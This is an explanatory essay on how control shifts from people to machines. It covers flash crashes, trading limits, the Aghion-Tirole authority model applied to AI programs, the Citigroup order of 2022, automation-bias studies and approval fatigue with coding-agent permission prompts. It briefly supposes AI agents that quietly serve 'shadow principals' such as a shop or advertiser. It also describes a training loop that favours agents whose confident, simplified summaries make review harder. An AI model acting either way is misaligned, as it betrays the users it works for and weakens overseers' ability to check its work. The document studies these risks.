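Some price movements end before a person can respond. Nanex, a data firm, used the name "mini flash crash" for a rise or fall of at least 0.8% in one stock within 1.5 seconds, through at least ten trades with no reversal. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues drew wide attention to such events in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013). In an earlier version, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), they counted 18,520 between 2006 and 2011, or about a dozen per trading day. They concluded that the market changed from a mixture of people and machines to machines alone below about 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 for upward spikes.

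Later work has cast doubt on the idea that programs reacting to one another cause most mini flash crashes. Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018) studied 5,529 of these crashes from 2007 and 2008 in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*. If programs had been reacting to each other's trades, the price should have moved in many small steps. In about 60% of cases, however, a single order moved it by at least 0.5%, and a person can place such an order as easily as a program can. Their data recorded times only to the second, a weakness they acknowledged.

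*Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025), from the same research group, repeated the analysis with much finer timings for 100 heavily traded stocks. It found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021, although 444 of the 2021 events occurred in American Airlines shares on one day in January. The biggest price jumps tended to coincide with low trading volume, and the gap between the best buying and selling prices widened before an event began. Both findings suggest that the main cause is a brief shortage of waiting orders, which any kind of trader can create by cancelling orders.

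The two later studies convincingly explain what starts many of the spikes, but their findings do not help a person stop one. Whoever places the first order, the spike is over within 1.5 seconds, so only a restriction already in force can affect it.

### Limits that machines enforce

People therefore exercise much of their control over fast trading beforehand, by choosing limits that machines apply. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so its $2 million limit would have stopped the router in about one second if it had blocked further orders. Even a $100 million limit would have done so in about 40 seconds. Some strategies in one of Knight's trading groups already shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits, but Knight had not applied this technique to the router.

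The SEC had required such blocks before the failure. It adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010, and most of the rule took effect the following July. A broker with direct access to an exchange must have controls that block orders before they reach the exchange if they would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, if their price or size looks wrong, or if they appear to be duplicates. The broker must review the controls every year, and its chief executive must certify them. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty against Knight in the first case under the rule. A warning that a trader can dismiss gives weaker protection than a block, as a mistaken order at Citigroup showed in 2022.

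If the limits fail, a kill function lets a firm or an exchange cancel all of a trader's outstanding orders in one step. In January 2018, European Union rules under the MiFID II directive began requiring firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill function, and monitoring systems that raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. Britain kept these requirements when it left the EU. Like the crane driver's stop control, a kill function lets the overseer act before diagnosing the problem, but it cannot reverse trades that have already happened.

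Exchanges have limits of their own. After the 2010 crash, US exchanges began to halt trading in any large company's shares for five minutes if the price had moved 10% in the previous five. From 2013 they replaced these halts with price bands, which let trading continue but only at prices close to the recent average. For most large companies the band was 5% either side of that average, and trading stopped for five minutes if the price stayed at the edge for 15 seconds. Even a 10% band would have prevented the sale of Accenture shares at one cent, because it would have blocked any trade below about $36. US exchanges also stop the whole market if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, and did so on four days in March 2020. In the EU and Britain, each exchange sets its own thresholds for halting.

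Limits that protect one firm can harm others. On 6 May 2010, each firm whose system paused was sensibly protecting its own money, but the regulators concluded that buyers can become scarce when many firms withdraw at once. The exchange's pause in the E-mini stopped buyers and sellers together, so nobody could sell into an empty market while it lasted. But the pause did not apply to shares, and more than three minutes after the E-mini resumed trading, Accenture's share price fell to one cent. CME Group afterwards asked for uniform price limits across both markets.

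Someone also has to check that the limits work. Knight's compliance department had concluded that the firm met the market access rule, after a review that mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they ran as intended. The review did not cover what would happen if the router itself went wrong. Nine months before the failure, one of Knight's trading desks had lost nearly $7.5 million by mistakenly using test data in live trading, and the firm fixed that fault without asking whether others like it were possible. In March 2012 the chief executive signed the yearly certificate, with assurances from eight senior employees.

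Gaps of this kind still occur. In November 2026 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority told wholesale banks to strengthen their algorithmic trading controls, as Jakubowski (2026) reported in *FCA warns banks over trading controls and T+1 settlement risks*. It had found failures that led to undetected gaps in monitoring and unintended trading positions.

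## How information shifts control

Knight Capital's staff tried to find out what was wrong with their router, but many people with formal authority don't try very hard to inform themselves, because it takes effort and a subordinate's proposal is usually good enough. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) shows how control can pass to a subordinate in this way even when nobody is in a hurry and the superior has the right to overrule any proposal.

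### A superior, a subordinate and a proposal

Suppose the frozen-food warehouse needs a new refrigeration system and has offers from several suppliers. The manager wants the system cheapest to run, and the operator wants the one easiest to maintain. The offers look alike until someone studies them, and at least one would be a disaster, so neither person would pick blindly.

The two study the offers separately. The manager, who is the superior, learns everything about them with probability E and otherwise learns nothing. The operator, the subordinate, learns everything with probability e. Effort raises these probabilities, at costs gP(E) and gA(e) that climb ever more steeply. The operator then makes a proposal and the manager chooses, with three possible results:

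- If the manager is informed (probability E), the manager picks their own favourite, whatever the operator proposes.
- If only the operator is informed (probability (1 − E)e), the operator proposes the operator's favourite and the manager accepts it.
- If neither is informed (probability (1 − E)(1 − e)), the operator admits it and they buy nothing.

An uninformed manager rubber-stamps the operator's proposal. The manager's favourite option is worth B to the manager, and the operator's favourite is worth αB to the manager on average. The congruence α, a number between 0 and 1, measures how far the operator's best option is also good for the manager. Even if α is only 0.2, accepting is better than buying nothing, and any other purchase would be a guess.

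Let b be the operator's benefit from the operator's own favourite, and βb the operator's average benefit from the manager's. The expected payoffs are

superior: E·B + (1 − E)·e·αB − gP(E)

subordinate: E·βb + (1 − E)·e·b − gA(e)

Each of them adds effort until a little more would cost as much as it brings in, given what the other is doing:

(1 − αe)B = g'P(E)

(1 − E)b = g'A(e)

Under the first condition, the superior gains less from studying the offers when the subordinate is likely to be informed (high e) or wants much the same thing (high α). Under the second, the subordinate benefits from studying them only when the superior is uninformed, and so puts less effort into it when the superior studies them more closely.

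### A worked example

If B = b = 1 and α = 0.7, with marginal costs of 2E for the superior and e for the subordinate, the conditions become 1 − 0.7e = 2E and 1 − E = e. Solving them gives E ≈ 0.23 and e ≈ 0.77.

The superior is informed in 23% of cases and decides those. In 59%, only the subordinate is informed, and the proposal goes through. In the other 18%, neither knows enough and nothing happens. The subordinate therefore decides 59 of every 82 decisions taken, or about 72%, without formal authority.

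If the superior's cost of attention doubles, so that the marginal cost is 4E, then E falls to 0.09 and e rises to 0.91. The subordinate then settles about 90% of the decisions taken, even though the superior's right to overrule has not changed.

These quadratic costs relax Aghion and Tirole's assumption that the marginal cost of information grows without limit as a person approaches certainty. That assumption ensures that nobody is ever certain. With quadratic costs, a subordinate who was never overruled would be certain, though both probabilities stay below 1 in the two cases above.

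The example also narrows the claim that control goes to the best-informed component. Superior and subordinate are both informed in 18% of cases, and the superior's choice prevails in all of them. The subordinate gains control only when it knows something the superior does not, and gathering more information does not help it if the superior has learned enough to choose.

### Overload

A superior with several subordinates must divide attention among them. Aghion and Tirole assume that the cost of attention depends on the total, so with m identical subordinates the superior's condition becomes (1 − αe)B = g'P(mE). In the example, adding a second subordinate has the same effect on each decision as doubling that cost, and each subordinate settles 90% of their own decisions. With ten subordinates, the superior is informed about any one decision less than 2% of the time, and the subordinates settle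 about 98%.

A higher cost of attention may even leave the superior better off. In the one-subordinate example, doubling that cost raises the superior's payoff from 0.59 to 0.65, because the subordinate works harder when interference is unlikely. The superior makes fewer of the decisions, but far fewer come to nothing for lack of research. With other costs or a lower α, the superior may not gain, because the superior also has to endorse more second-best proposals.

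A superior could promise not to interfere, but the promise would be hard to believe, because once a proposal arrives, the superior benefits from looking at it. Aghion and Tirole remark that the superior would do better to commit to playing golf, but that commitment isn't credible either, whereas being overloaded is. They conclude that a firm of the best size is always somewhat overloaded, meaning that one more employee would take up attention worth more than what they bring in, if everyone else's effort stayed the same.

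Going further and giving away the formal right would raise the superior's payoff to 0.70 in the example, although that figure depends on the quadratic costs, which let an undisturbed subordinate become certain. If α were 0.3, the superior should keep the right, because the payoff would be 0.35 instead of 0.30. A superior who already knows the subject well should usually keep the right too, because the subordinate's research adds little.

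Adding overseers can weaken oversight. Suppose two owners share the profit equally, and either may investigate at their own cost. Each gains only half of what their investigation brings in, and may find that the other has already done the work. In the example, moving from one owner to two lowers the chance that at least one owner is informed from 23% to 18%, and raises the subordinate's share of decisions from 72% to 78%. Aghion and Tirole show that the effect can reverse if costs rise very steeply, since two people can then each do a little at low cost.

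### Urgency

Urgency also leads to rubber-stamping, even when the superior could check in time. Suppose the operator proposes a plan that would save electricity every minute until midnight, but needs the manager's approval to start. The plan saves 70% as much as the best plan would. The manager could look for the best plan, which takes 30 minutes on average, with the same chance of success in every minute.

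Each minute of searching forgoes a minute of savings at the 70% rate. In return, it brings a one-in-thirty chance of gaining the missing 30% for the rest of the evening. Searching is therefore worthwhile only while

(minutes left) × (1 − α)/30 > α

For α = 0.7, this means more than 70 minutes. With two hours to go, the manager should search for up to 50 minutes and has an 81% chance of finding the best plan. With 75 minutes to go, the limit falls to five minutes and the chance to 15%. With an hour to go, the manager should sign at once, even though searching until midnight would give an 86% chance of finding the best plan.

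The manager therefore checks less carefully when less time is left. Aghion and Tirole prove this for a more general case, in which later profits count for less and each further minute of searching is less likely to succeed. Greater congruence strengthens the effect. At α = 0.95, the manager would not search at all with less than 570 minutes left.

Unlike a person who can't respond before the commit point, the manager has time to respond but chooses not to because delay has drawbacks. A designer who measures only how long people need to check would overestimate how often they will do so.

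### Reversing a decision at a cost

The manager's dilemma would mostly disappear if the plan could run during the search. Aghion and Tirole call this arrangement contingent delegation. The subordinate starts without asking, and the superior stays on the loop and may review the result and reverse it, though reversing it causes a significant loss.

Suppose reversing a subordinate's decision costs $50,000 and the superior discovers a better option. The superior will reverse the decision if the better option is worth $200,000 more, but not if it is worth only $20,000 more. The subordinate therefore controls every decision where the superior would gain less from a reversal than it costs. Aghion and Tirole's political example is impeachment, which lets a legislature take authority back from a president but is difficult enough that it seldom tries.

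A superior may also let small matters pass to build a reputation for intervening only in important ones, which encourages subordinates to take the initiative. Aghion and Tirole distinguish this from rubber-stamping. The working test for functional control supports the distinction, because the superior has the information to refuse and would refuse a worse proposal.

Contingent delegation is a common way to use AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a person's behalf. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a primer based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, describes one form of oversight in which an auditor reconstructs an agent's actions afterward. According to the primer, agents work fast and across many systems, so a small mistake can spread quickly. Reversal then gets harder while the auditor is still reading, and more and more errors become impractical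 to undo.

### The model in the laboratory

In *The Lure of Authority* (2013), Fehr, Herz and Wilkening turned the model into a card game for paid volunteers in Zurich. Of 35 face-down cards, one was best for the superior, another was best for the subordinate and the rest were worthless. A face-up card paid both players a little. Each player bought a chance of seeing all the hidden cards, and the subordinate then recommended one. Before either player bought a chance, the superior could give the subordinate the right to choose the card.

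Superiors who kept the right to decide always chose the option they preferred when they had seen the cards, and followed the recommendation in 94.1% of cases when they had not. The model's central mechanism therefore worked much as Aghion and Tirole had described.

Whoever had the right to choose tended to work harder than the theory predicts, and the other player less hard. Between 30% and 50% of subordinates, depending on the version of the game, made no effort at all, although a little would have been profitable. In one version with low congruence, the theory gives the superior a 55% chance of being informed and the subordinate 25%, so the subordinate should settle about 17% of the choices between hidden cards. The superior's actual effort was roughly ten points higher and the subordinate's roughly ten points lower, which would cut the subordinate's share to about 7%.

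Superiors also kept formal authority when doing so cost them money. In the two versions where they should always have delegated it, they did so only 35.5% and 42.7% of the time, and those who delegated earned 30% and 45% more than those who did not. Fehr and colleagues suspect that people dislike being overruled, since superiors who delegated and were then overruled were less likely to delegate again.

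People in charge may pay more attention than the model predicts, at least in a ten-round card game with a human subordinate and few distractions. This result is weak evidence of how closely an operator would attend to an alarm on a night shift after hearing hundreds of others.

### Choosing between an employee and an AI

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts the model to a firm that can give formal authority to an employee or to an AI. The AI takes over the superior's research and, without effort, finds the best option for the firm with probability E. The employee still has to work to become informed, and has preferences that differ from the firm's.

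If the AI has authority, the employee's work matters only when the AI finds nothing, so the employee chooses effort e so that (1 − E)b = g'(e). If the employee has authority, the AI's suggestion is only a fallback, worth βb to the employee, and the condition becomes (1 − βE)b = g'(e). The employee works harder with authority than without it. When the AI has authority, Athey and colleagues write, the employee is tempted to "fall asleep at the wheel".

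The employee's lost effort can outweigh the AI's contribution. In an example where α = 0.9, β = 0.5, B = b = 1 and the employee's marginal cost is e, the employee always becomes informed without an AI, and the firm's payoff is 0.90. If an AI that succeeds half the time has authority, the employee's chance of being informed drops to 50% and the firm's payoff to about 0.73. If the same AI only advises, the payoff is 0.80. An AI with authority would have to succeed more than about 89% of the time for the firm to do better than with no AI.

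A firm may therefore prefer a less reliable AI than it could have, so that its employees keep making an effort. Athey and colleagues describe an "antagonistic" AI, deliberately biased towards options that employees dislike, so that employees will do their own research to avoid them. But if the AI is good enough (E at least as large as α), the firm should give it authority no matter how hard the employee would otherwise work.

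Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people made less effort when an AI's estimates were more certain, but found no reason to withhold those estimates. They paid about 1,500 people to judge whether statements were true, and showed them an AI's estimate of the probability. People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when the AI rated it at 50%. Agarwal and colleagues predicted that hiding the estimates would cut accuracy from 73.5% to 67.3%, and a second experiment confirmed that hiding them lowered accuracy. Employees with more expertise than these participants might lose more accuracy by making less effort.

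### When the subordinate is a program

In Athey, Bryan and Gans's model, the AI works on the superior's side, but in much automation the program is the subordinate, making proposals for a person to approve. Aghion and Tirole wrote about people, and not all of their assumptions apply to programs.

A program has no effort to motivate. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, observe that most people dislike work, whereas developers can, at least ostensibly, design an AI agent's rewards so that it does not shirk. Suppose a program is informed 77% of the time however closely anyone watches it, and compare it with the human subordinate of the worked example when attention becomes twice as expensive:

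| Subordinate | Superior's cost of attention | Superior informed | Subordinate informed | Decisions the subordinate settles | Superior's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person or program | Normal | 23% | 77% | 72% | 0.59 |
| Person | Double | 9% | 91% | 90% | 0.65 |
| Program | Double | 12% | 77% | 86% | 0.57 |

Control shifts to a program almost as much as it would to a human subordinate, but the superior gets no added initiative in return. Managers who take on too many human subordinates can say that they are encouraging initiative. Under the model, that justification doesn't apply to giving one person forty programs to watch, though doing so may still save wages.

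The subordinate in Aghion and Tirole's model also makes no proposal when uninformed, which is partly why rubber-stamping is rational there. A program may make a proposal even without a sound basis for one. If the program in the table always proposes something, 23% of its proposals are guesses. An uninformed superior should then accept its proposals only if a guess loses less than 2.3B on average, because larger losses would outweigh the gains from the good proposals.

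The model also leaves out partial knowledge. An overseer may know something the program doesn't, such as from a phone call that a delivery will arrive early, and this can justify a refusal without studying the other options. The value of such context depends on the task and the program. In the August 2026 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimated the share of statements best left to people at 45.5% with GPT-4o, which their experiment used, and 13.9% with the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol, which could also search the web. Leaving those 13.9% to people raised overall accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points compared with full automation.

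Aghion and Tirole's model assumes that a superior gathers information independently of the subordinate, but the overseer of an automated system often doesn't, and so knows less than the model assumes. For example, if an operator checks a controller's output against a screen fed by the same stuck thermometer, the check won't reveal the error. A program that draws up the list of options has a similar advantage over the person who approves its work. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority to such systems, arguing that a program can acquire real authority by choosing the options and framing the trade-offs, while managers keep the formal right to sign off.

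### The price of trusting a good program

The better a program serves its superior, the less the superior gains by checking it. Suppose a program is informed in 95% of cases and has a congruence of 0.95. With the superior's costs from the worked example, the superior is informed in only 5% of cases, and the program makes 95% of the decisions taken.

A rational overseer may accept proposals from a program that is less accurate than they are. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) shows that a person will accept the program's answer if the effort of working out their own exceeds the difference in accuracy multiplied by what is at stake. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) uses a fuller model in which workers can also check the program's answer. In one of its settings, a worker is right 75% of the time and the program 65%, and the worker gains 8 from a success and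 loses 6 from a failure. The stake is therefore 14 and the difference in accuracy is 0.1, so a worker who is poor at spotting the program's errors will hand over the whole task once the effort of doing it by hand exceeds 1.4.

Control shifts abruptly in this model, unlike in Aghion and Tirole's. The worker does everything at a cost of 1.3 but nothing at 1.5. The employer, who loses more than the worker when a task fails, is worse off after the shift.

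Paying people to check a program's output gets more expensive as the program improves. Suppose a reviewer earns a bonus for each correct result. If the program errs once in ten cases, careful checking affects the bonus in at most one case in ten. If it errs once in a thousand, the bonus has to be a hundred times larger to justify the same care. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) credits Bastani and Cachon with the general result that, under some payment schemes, the cost of sustaining human effort can grow rapidly as AI becomes more accurate.

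All of this depends on how congruent the overseer believes the system to be, and that belief may be wrong. AI researchers use the term alignment for much the same property, meaning whether a system pursues what people want. Hadfield and Koh compare the rewards that developers specify to an incomplete contract, one that cannot cover every case, so nobody can be sure what an AI agent is optimising. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, add that an agent may also serve its developer, a platform or an advertiser, whom they call "shadow principals". For example, a shopping agent could be highly congruent with the shop rather than the buyer.

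An overseer can learn about congruence from a program's record, and *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes a policy that keeps adjusting an AI's authority as evidence comes in. But rare failures may not appear in the record, and α is an average. Aghion and Tirole mostly assume that a subordinate's preferred option never seriously harms the superior. Suppose instead that 95% of a program's proposals are worth B and the other 5% cause a loss. If that loss exceeds 19B, an uninformed overseer should refuse every proposal, however good the last fifty were. Where both parties know in advance which option is harmful, Aghion and Tirole's solution is to forbid it beforehand, as an exchange or a broker does with a price limit, so that the superior doesn't need to have attention to spare when the proposal arrives.

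## When people approve what a machine proposes

A price limit works whether or not anyone is paying attention. Many systems instead ask a person to approve each proposal. A person can notice problems that nobody thought to write a limit for, so this seems safer. But any of several things set before the person answers can determine the result: which cases reach them, which answers they can give, what evidence they see, what happens if they do nothing, and what consequences they face for refusing.

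### Before the person answers

Suppose a hospital uses a program to screen recordings of heart sounds, and a doctor reviews its findings. If the program forwards only the recordings it classes as abnormal, the doctor can correct its false alarms but will never hear the murmurs it missed. If 50 of 1,000 patients have a murmur and the program misses five, even a doctor who makes no errors can find only 45.

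The options on the screen also limit what the doctor can decide. If the only buttons are "refer" and "discharge", the doctor has no way to ask for a new recording in a quieter room.

The doctor may also depend on the program for evidence about the case. *When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial in Lahore, Pakistan, in which researchers planted an error in an AI's advice. The AI suggested the wrong neurological disease and cited a muscle test that the physicians had never received.

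The default determines what happens to every case the doctor doesn't review. If 200 recordings are waiting and the doctor has time for 120, the other 80 may stay in the queue or go into the patients' records with the program's classifications.

Finally, rejecting a machine's proposal can be legally risky. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a study in which Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues showed mock jurors malpractice cases where a radiologist had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Jurors sided with the plaintiff more often if an AI had flagged the condition than if it had also missed it. When the AI had flagged it, they sided with the plaintiff 72.9% of the time for the brain bleed and 78.7% for the cancer, though some would have done so anyway. Jurors who knew the AI's error rate were less likely to rule against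 the radiologist.

A reviewer who expects blame for refusing may approve a proposal despite having studied it closely, unlike the uninformed superior for whom rubber-stamping is rational. Let p be the probability that the proposal is bad, L the reviewer's loss from approving a bad one, and C the reviewer's loss from refusing a good one. The reviewer gains by refusing only if

p > C / (C + L)

A reviewer who loses 1 for refusing a good proposal (C = 1) and 4 for approving a bad one (L = 4) refuses when the risk that the proposal is bad exceeds 20%. If the employer loses 1 and 99 from the same mistakes, it would want a refusal at any risk above 1%. The reviewer therefore approves every proposal with a risk between 1% and 20%, against the employer's interest.

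### The Citigroup order of 2 May 2022

A mistaken order at Citigroup shows how these choices can combine. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises Britain's banks and largest investment firms, fined the bank's London subsidiary a total of £61.6 million for the weak controls that allowed it. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) describe the morning of the order in detail.

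On a public holiday in Britain, a trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade, but typed 58 million into the box for units of a share index instead of the box for dollars. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the order system created a basket of orders in 349 stocks, worth $444 billion.

The screen showed the true value in several places, but the trader checked only one field, which multiplied the number of units by the index's last closing price. The price feed was unavailable, so the program used −1 instead, and the field showed −58,000,000, which looked like the intended sale.

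At 08:56 a window opened with 711 warnings. Only 18 lines were visible without scrolling, and at five seconds a line, reading them all would have taken about an hour. Sixty-five were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, and the rest were soft blocks. The warning from one soft block, which applied to any basket over $100 million, was at the bottom of the list and didn't show the basket's value because price data was missing. The trader could either override all the soft warnings or cancel everything, and chose to override them.

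The hard blocks removed 58 orders. A final window then showed the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

Habit may explain that last click. The trader had the decisive figure on the screen and could take as long as necessary to read it, so neither speed nor a lack of information was the cause. In an incident in November 2020, another trader on the same desk closed the same kind of warning window and said that traders saw it frequently because of problems with market data. Citigroup's internal auditors also reported that year that nobody was monitoring whether traders' overrides of soft blocks were appropriate.

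The orders went to an algorithm that would spread the sale over the rest of the day. Alerts about 284 unusually large orders appeared on a monitoring screen, but the team that normally watched it was on leave. The team covering for it was busy answering clients' questions about the falling market and trying to find the cause by calling other desks and checking newswires. A second monitoring team's system filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team sent an e-mail about the problem at 09:31.

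By then the trader had found the mistake by chance. At 09:07 the trader opened a risk report to check a colleague's booking, saw a large, growing position in the wrong direction and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 09:10:30. Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares and lost $48 million.

| What stopped the orders | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks at order entry | 58 | $248 billion |
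| Rejection by the trading system (missing data, closed markets) | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic suspension during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| The trader's cancellation | 42 | about $23 billion |

Automatic controls stopped about 94% of the basket by value. The trader's approvals stopped none of it, and the later cancellation stopped about 5%. The cancellation helped because the algorithm sold slowly, at roughly $100 million a minute, so most of the sale could still be stopped.

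People had chosen the limits behind these figures. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had a hard block on the value of a whole basket, which stood at $4 billion in 2022 and would have stopped the entire order, but in nine years nobody had extended it to London. Another control suspended trading in a stock once its price had moved by 15%. Staff had raised that threshold from 5% at the start of the pandemic and never reviewed it, so it caught only eight orders.

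Citigroup added the $4 billion block eleven days after the incident. The block would still let through a basket almost 70 times the size the trader intended, so a person has to notice any mistake below that limit.

### Automation bias

People who review a machine's proposals may accept its mistakes. Researchers use the term automation bias for the tendency to rely on a machine's suggestion instead of looking for evidence. In a 2010 review of the research, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. Their main explanation was that people with several things to do look less closely at a task that a machine seems to be handling well.

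More recent experiments have measured the effect in doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating in 79.7% of cases when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

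Those gaps include both the help radiologists got from correct suggestions and the harm from wrong ones. The effect is smaller when the comparison is with unaided doctors. Bihorac cites a study led by Sarah Jabbour, in which 457 American clinicians assessed patients with acute respiratory failure. When they saw predictions from a systematically biased AI, their accuracy fell 11.3 percentage points below their unaided level. Showing them which parts of the X-ray the AI had used did little to restore their accuracy.

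In the Lahore trial, all 44 physicians had first taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers. Those who could consult an AI with errors in three of its six suggestions scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for those whose AI was always accurate. The course may have reduced the effect of these errors, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the size of any reduction is unknown.

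### A heart-sound classifier that gets worse

An AI that has worked well for months can also start to fail, and the person who approves its answers is then supposed to notice. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. In their study, 18 final-year medical students and 30 physicians each classified 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. In fact, the researchers had set its answers by hand so that it was right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further clue that something was wrong.

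Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block of ten to 58% in the last. In the last block the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants were correct only when they refused the AI's answer. They therefore refused 58% of its answers and approved the other 42%. Few realised that the AI had deteriorated. Only 12.5% mentioned it unprompted afterwards, and 37.5% mentioned it when the researchers asked whether they had noticed any change.

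Half of the participants had to classify each recording before they saw the AI's answer, and could then change their minds. Schlicker and colleagues expected them to be harder to sway because they had already formed a view. But in the last block, this group got 52% right and the other group 65%. The first group's initial answers were about equally accurate in every block, so its members must have switched from correct answers to the AI's wrong ones. Their confidence in their initial answers still fell, and participants overall lost confidence in their own judgement faster than they lost trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the 96% figure led people to doubt themselves instead of the machine.

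The trial had 24 people in each group and ten recordings in each block, so it is weak evidence that forming a view first does harm. The mismatched pictures may also have affected the last block independently of the AI's advice. But the trial gives designers good reason not to assume that the technique works.

### Permission prompts and approval fatigue

People who use coding agents may have to approve far more proposals than a doctor does. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, can ask for permission before it runs a command on the user's computer, and may ask dozens or hundreds of times a day. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests.

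Anthropic also commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task in a test environment. At one point in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of a normal request, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This decline is usually called approval fatigue, in which people who have to approve many requests stop paying close attention to them.

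A classifier, a program that decides which commands may run, blocked 937 of the same dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six that the classifier allowed. Requiring a tester's approval as well as the classifier's would therefore have stopped 943, or 89.6%, which is little more than half a percentage point above the classifier alone.

Anthropic was arguing for its own product, and gave no figure for how often the classifier blocks harmless commands. The testers also had no files of their own to lose, so real users may be more careful. Still, these weaknesses don't easily explain a gap as large as the one between 14% and 89%. In August 2026 Anthropic began making the classifier the default approver on several subscription plans. This moves most users from approving commands themselves (in the loop) to supervising with the ability to interrupt (on the loop).

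About half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had already written a rule that let certain commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with approval requests switched off. OpenAI, which makes the rival agent Codex, found in its internal traffic that a sizeable minority of users allowed every command beginning with "python". A Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger, so such a rule removes most of the protection that approval provides. Gomes and McPeak, writing for the coding tool Cursor, also observed that people stop reading approval requests carefully after seeing enough of them.

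Yet the same Claude Code users who approved nearly every command rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. Users can judge a plan because they know better than the agent what they want done, but judging a command takes technical knowledge they may lack.

Experienced users may also supervise differently. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an earlier Anthropic analysis, found that new users interrupted the agent in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users were also more likely to let it run without approvals. New users let it do so in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Someone who has stopped approving individual commands may therefore still be watching the work, although experienced users could also interrupt more because they give the agent harder tasks.

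### Two arguments against relying on approval

Requiring people to catch a machine's mistakes could do harm if they often miss them. Ben Green made this case in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), after surveying 41 such policies. Green argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them, but that the policies still make an algorithm look safe. An agency can therefore adopt a faulty or contentious system without having to defend the system itself, and can blame the person who signed off when it fails. Green would require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using it at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works.

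Something similar can happen inside a firm. Citigroup's soft blocks counted as a control, and the bank kept them for years while its own auditors reported that nobody checked how traders used them. Green's argument is weaker where tests show that reviewers catch errors, but his proposal allows for that because the agency could present those tests.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing a machine also weakens a person's ability to oversee it. They build on the "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less able the operator is to step in when it fails. A person overseeing an AI agent has to follow a long stream of plans, commands and explanations that the agent produces faster than anyone can read. Meanwhile, the agent does the work that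 would have kept up that person's skill.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that could arise without any developer intending it. Developers often train AI systems on signs of users' approval. If tired users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training will favour agents that produce confident, simplified summaries, which make careful review even harder.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because authorising an agent's actions demands much more attention than judging the pages a search engine returns. They also argue that better explanations may not solve the problem, because a tired user might not read them, and an explanation can itself be wrong or increase misplaced trust.

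Their paper argues a position and reports no new data. The Anthropic experiment supports their claim about attention, since refusals became rarer within a single session. Neither that experiment nor the heart-sound trial lasted long enough to test for a loss of skill. Their proposed remedies include fewer and larger reviews, rotation between tasks, and separating the reviewer from anyone who benefits from an approval. They also recommend that users record their own view before seeing the agent's, but doing so did not help in the heart-sound trial.

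### Studies in which people and machines did well together

Approval can also work smoothly. *AI-interpreted echocardiograms comparable to human reports, may halve reading time* (Buzby, 2026) describes a trial in which cardiologists reviewed draft reports on heart ultrasounds. The AI's interpretations were no worse than human ones, within the margin the researchers had set, and its help made the reports more consistent. The cardiologists could not tell which drafts came from the AI. But if the drafts were already good, the trial doesn't show that the cardiologists would have caught a bad one.

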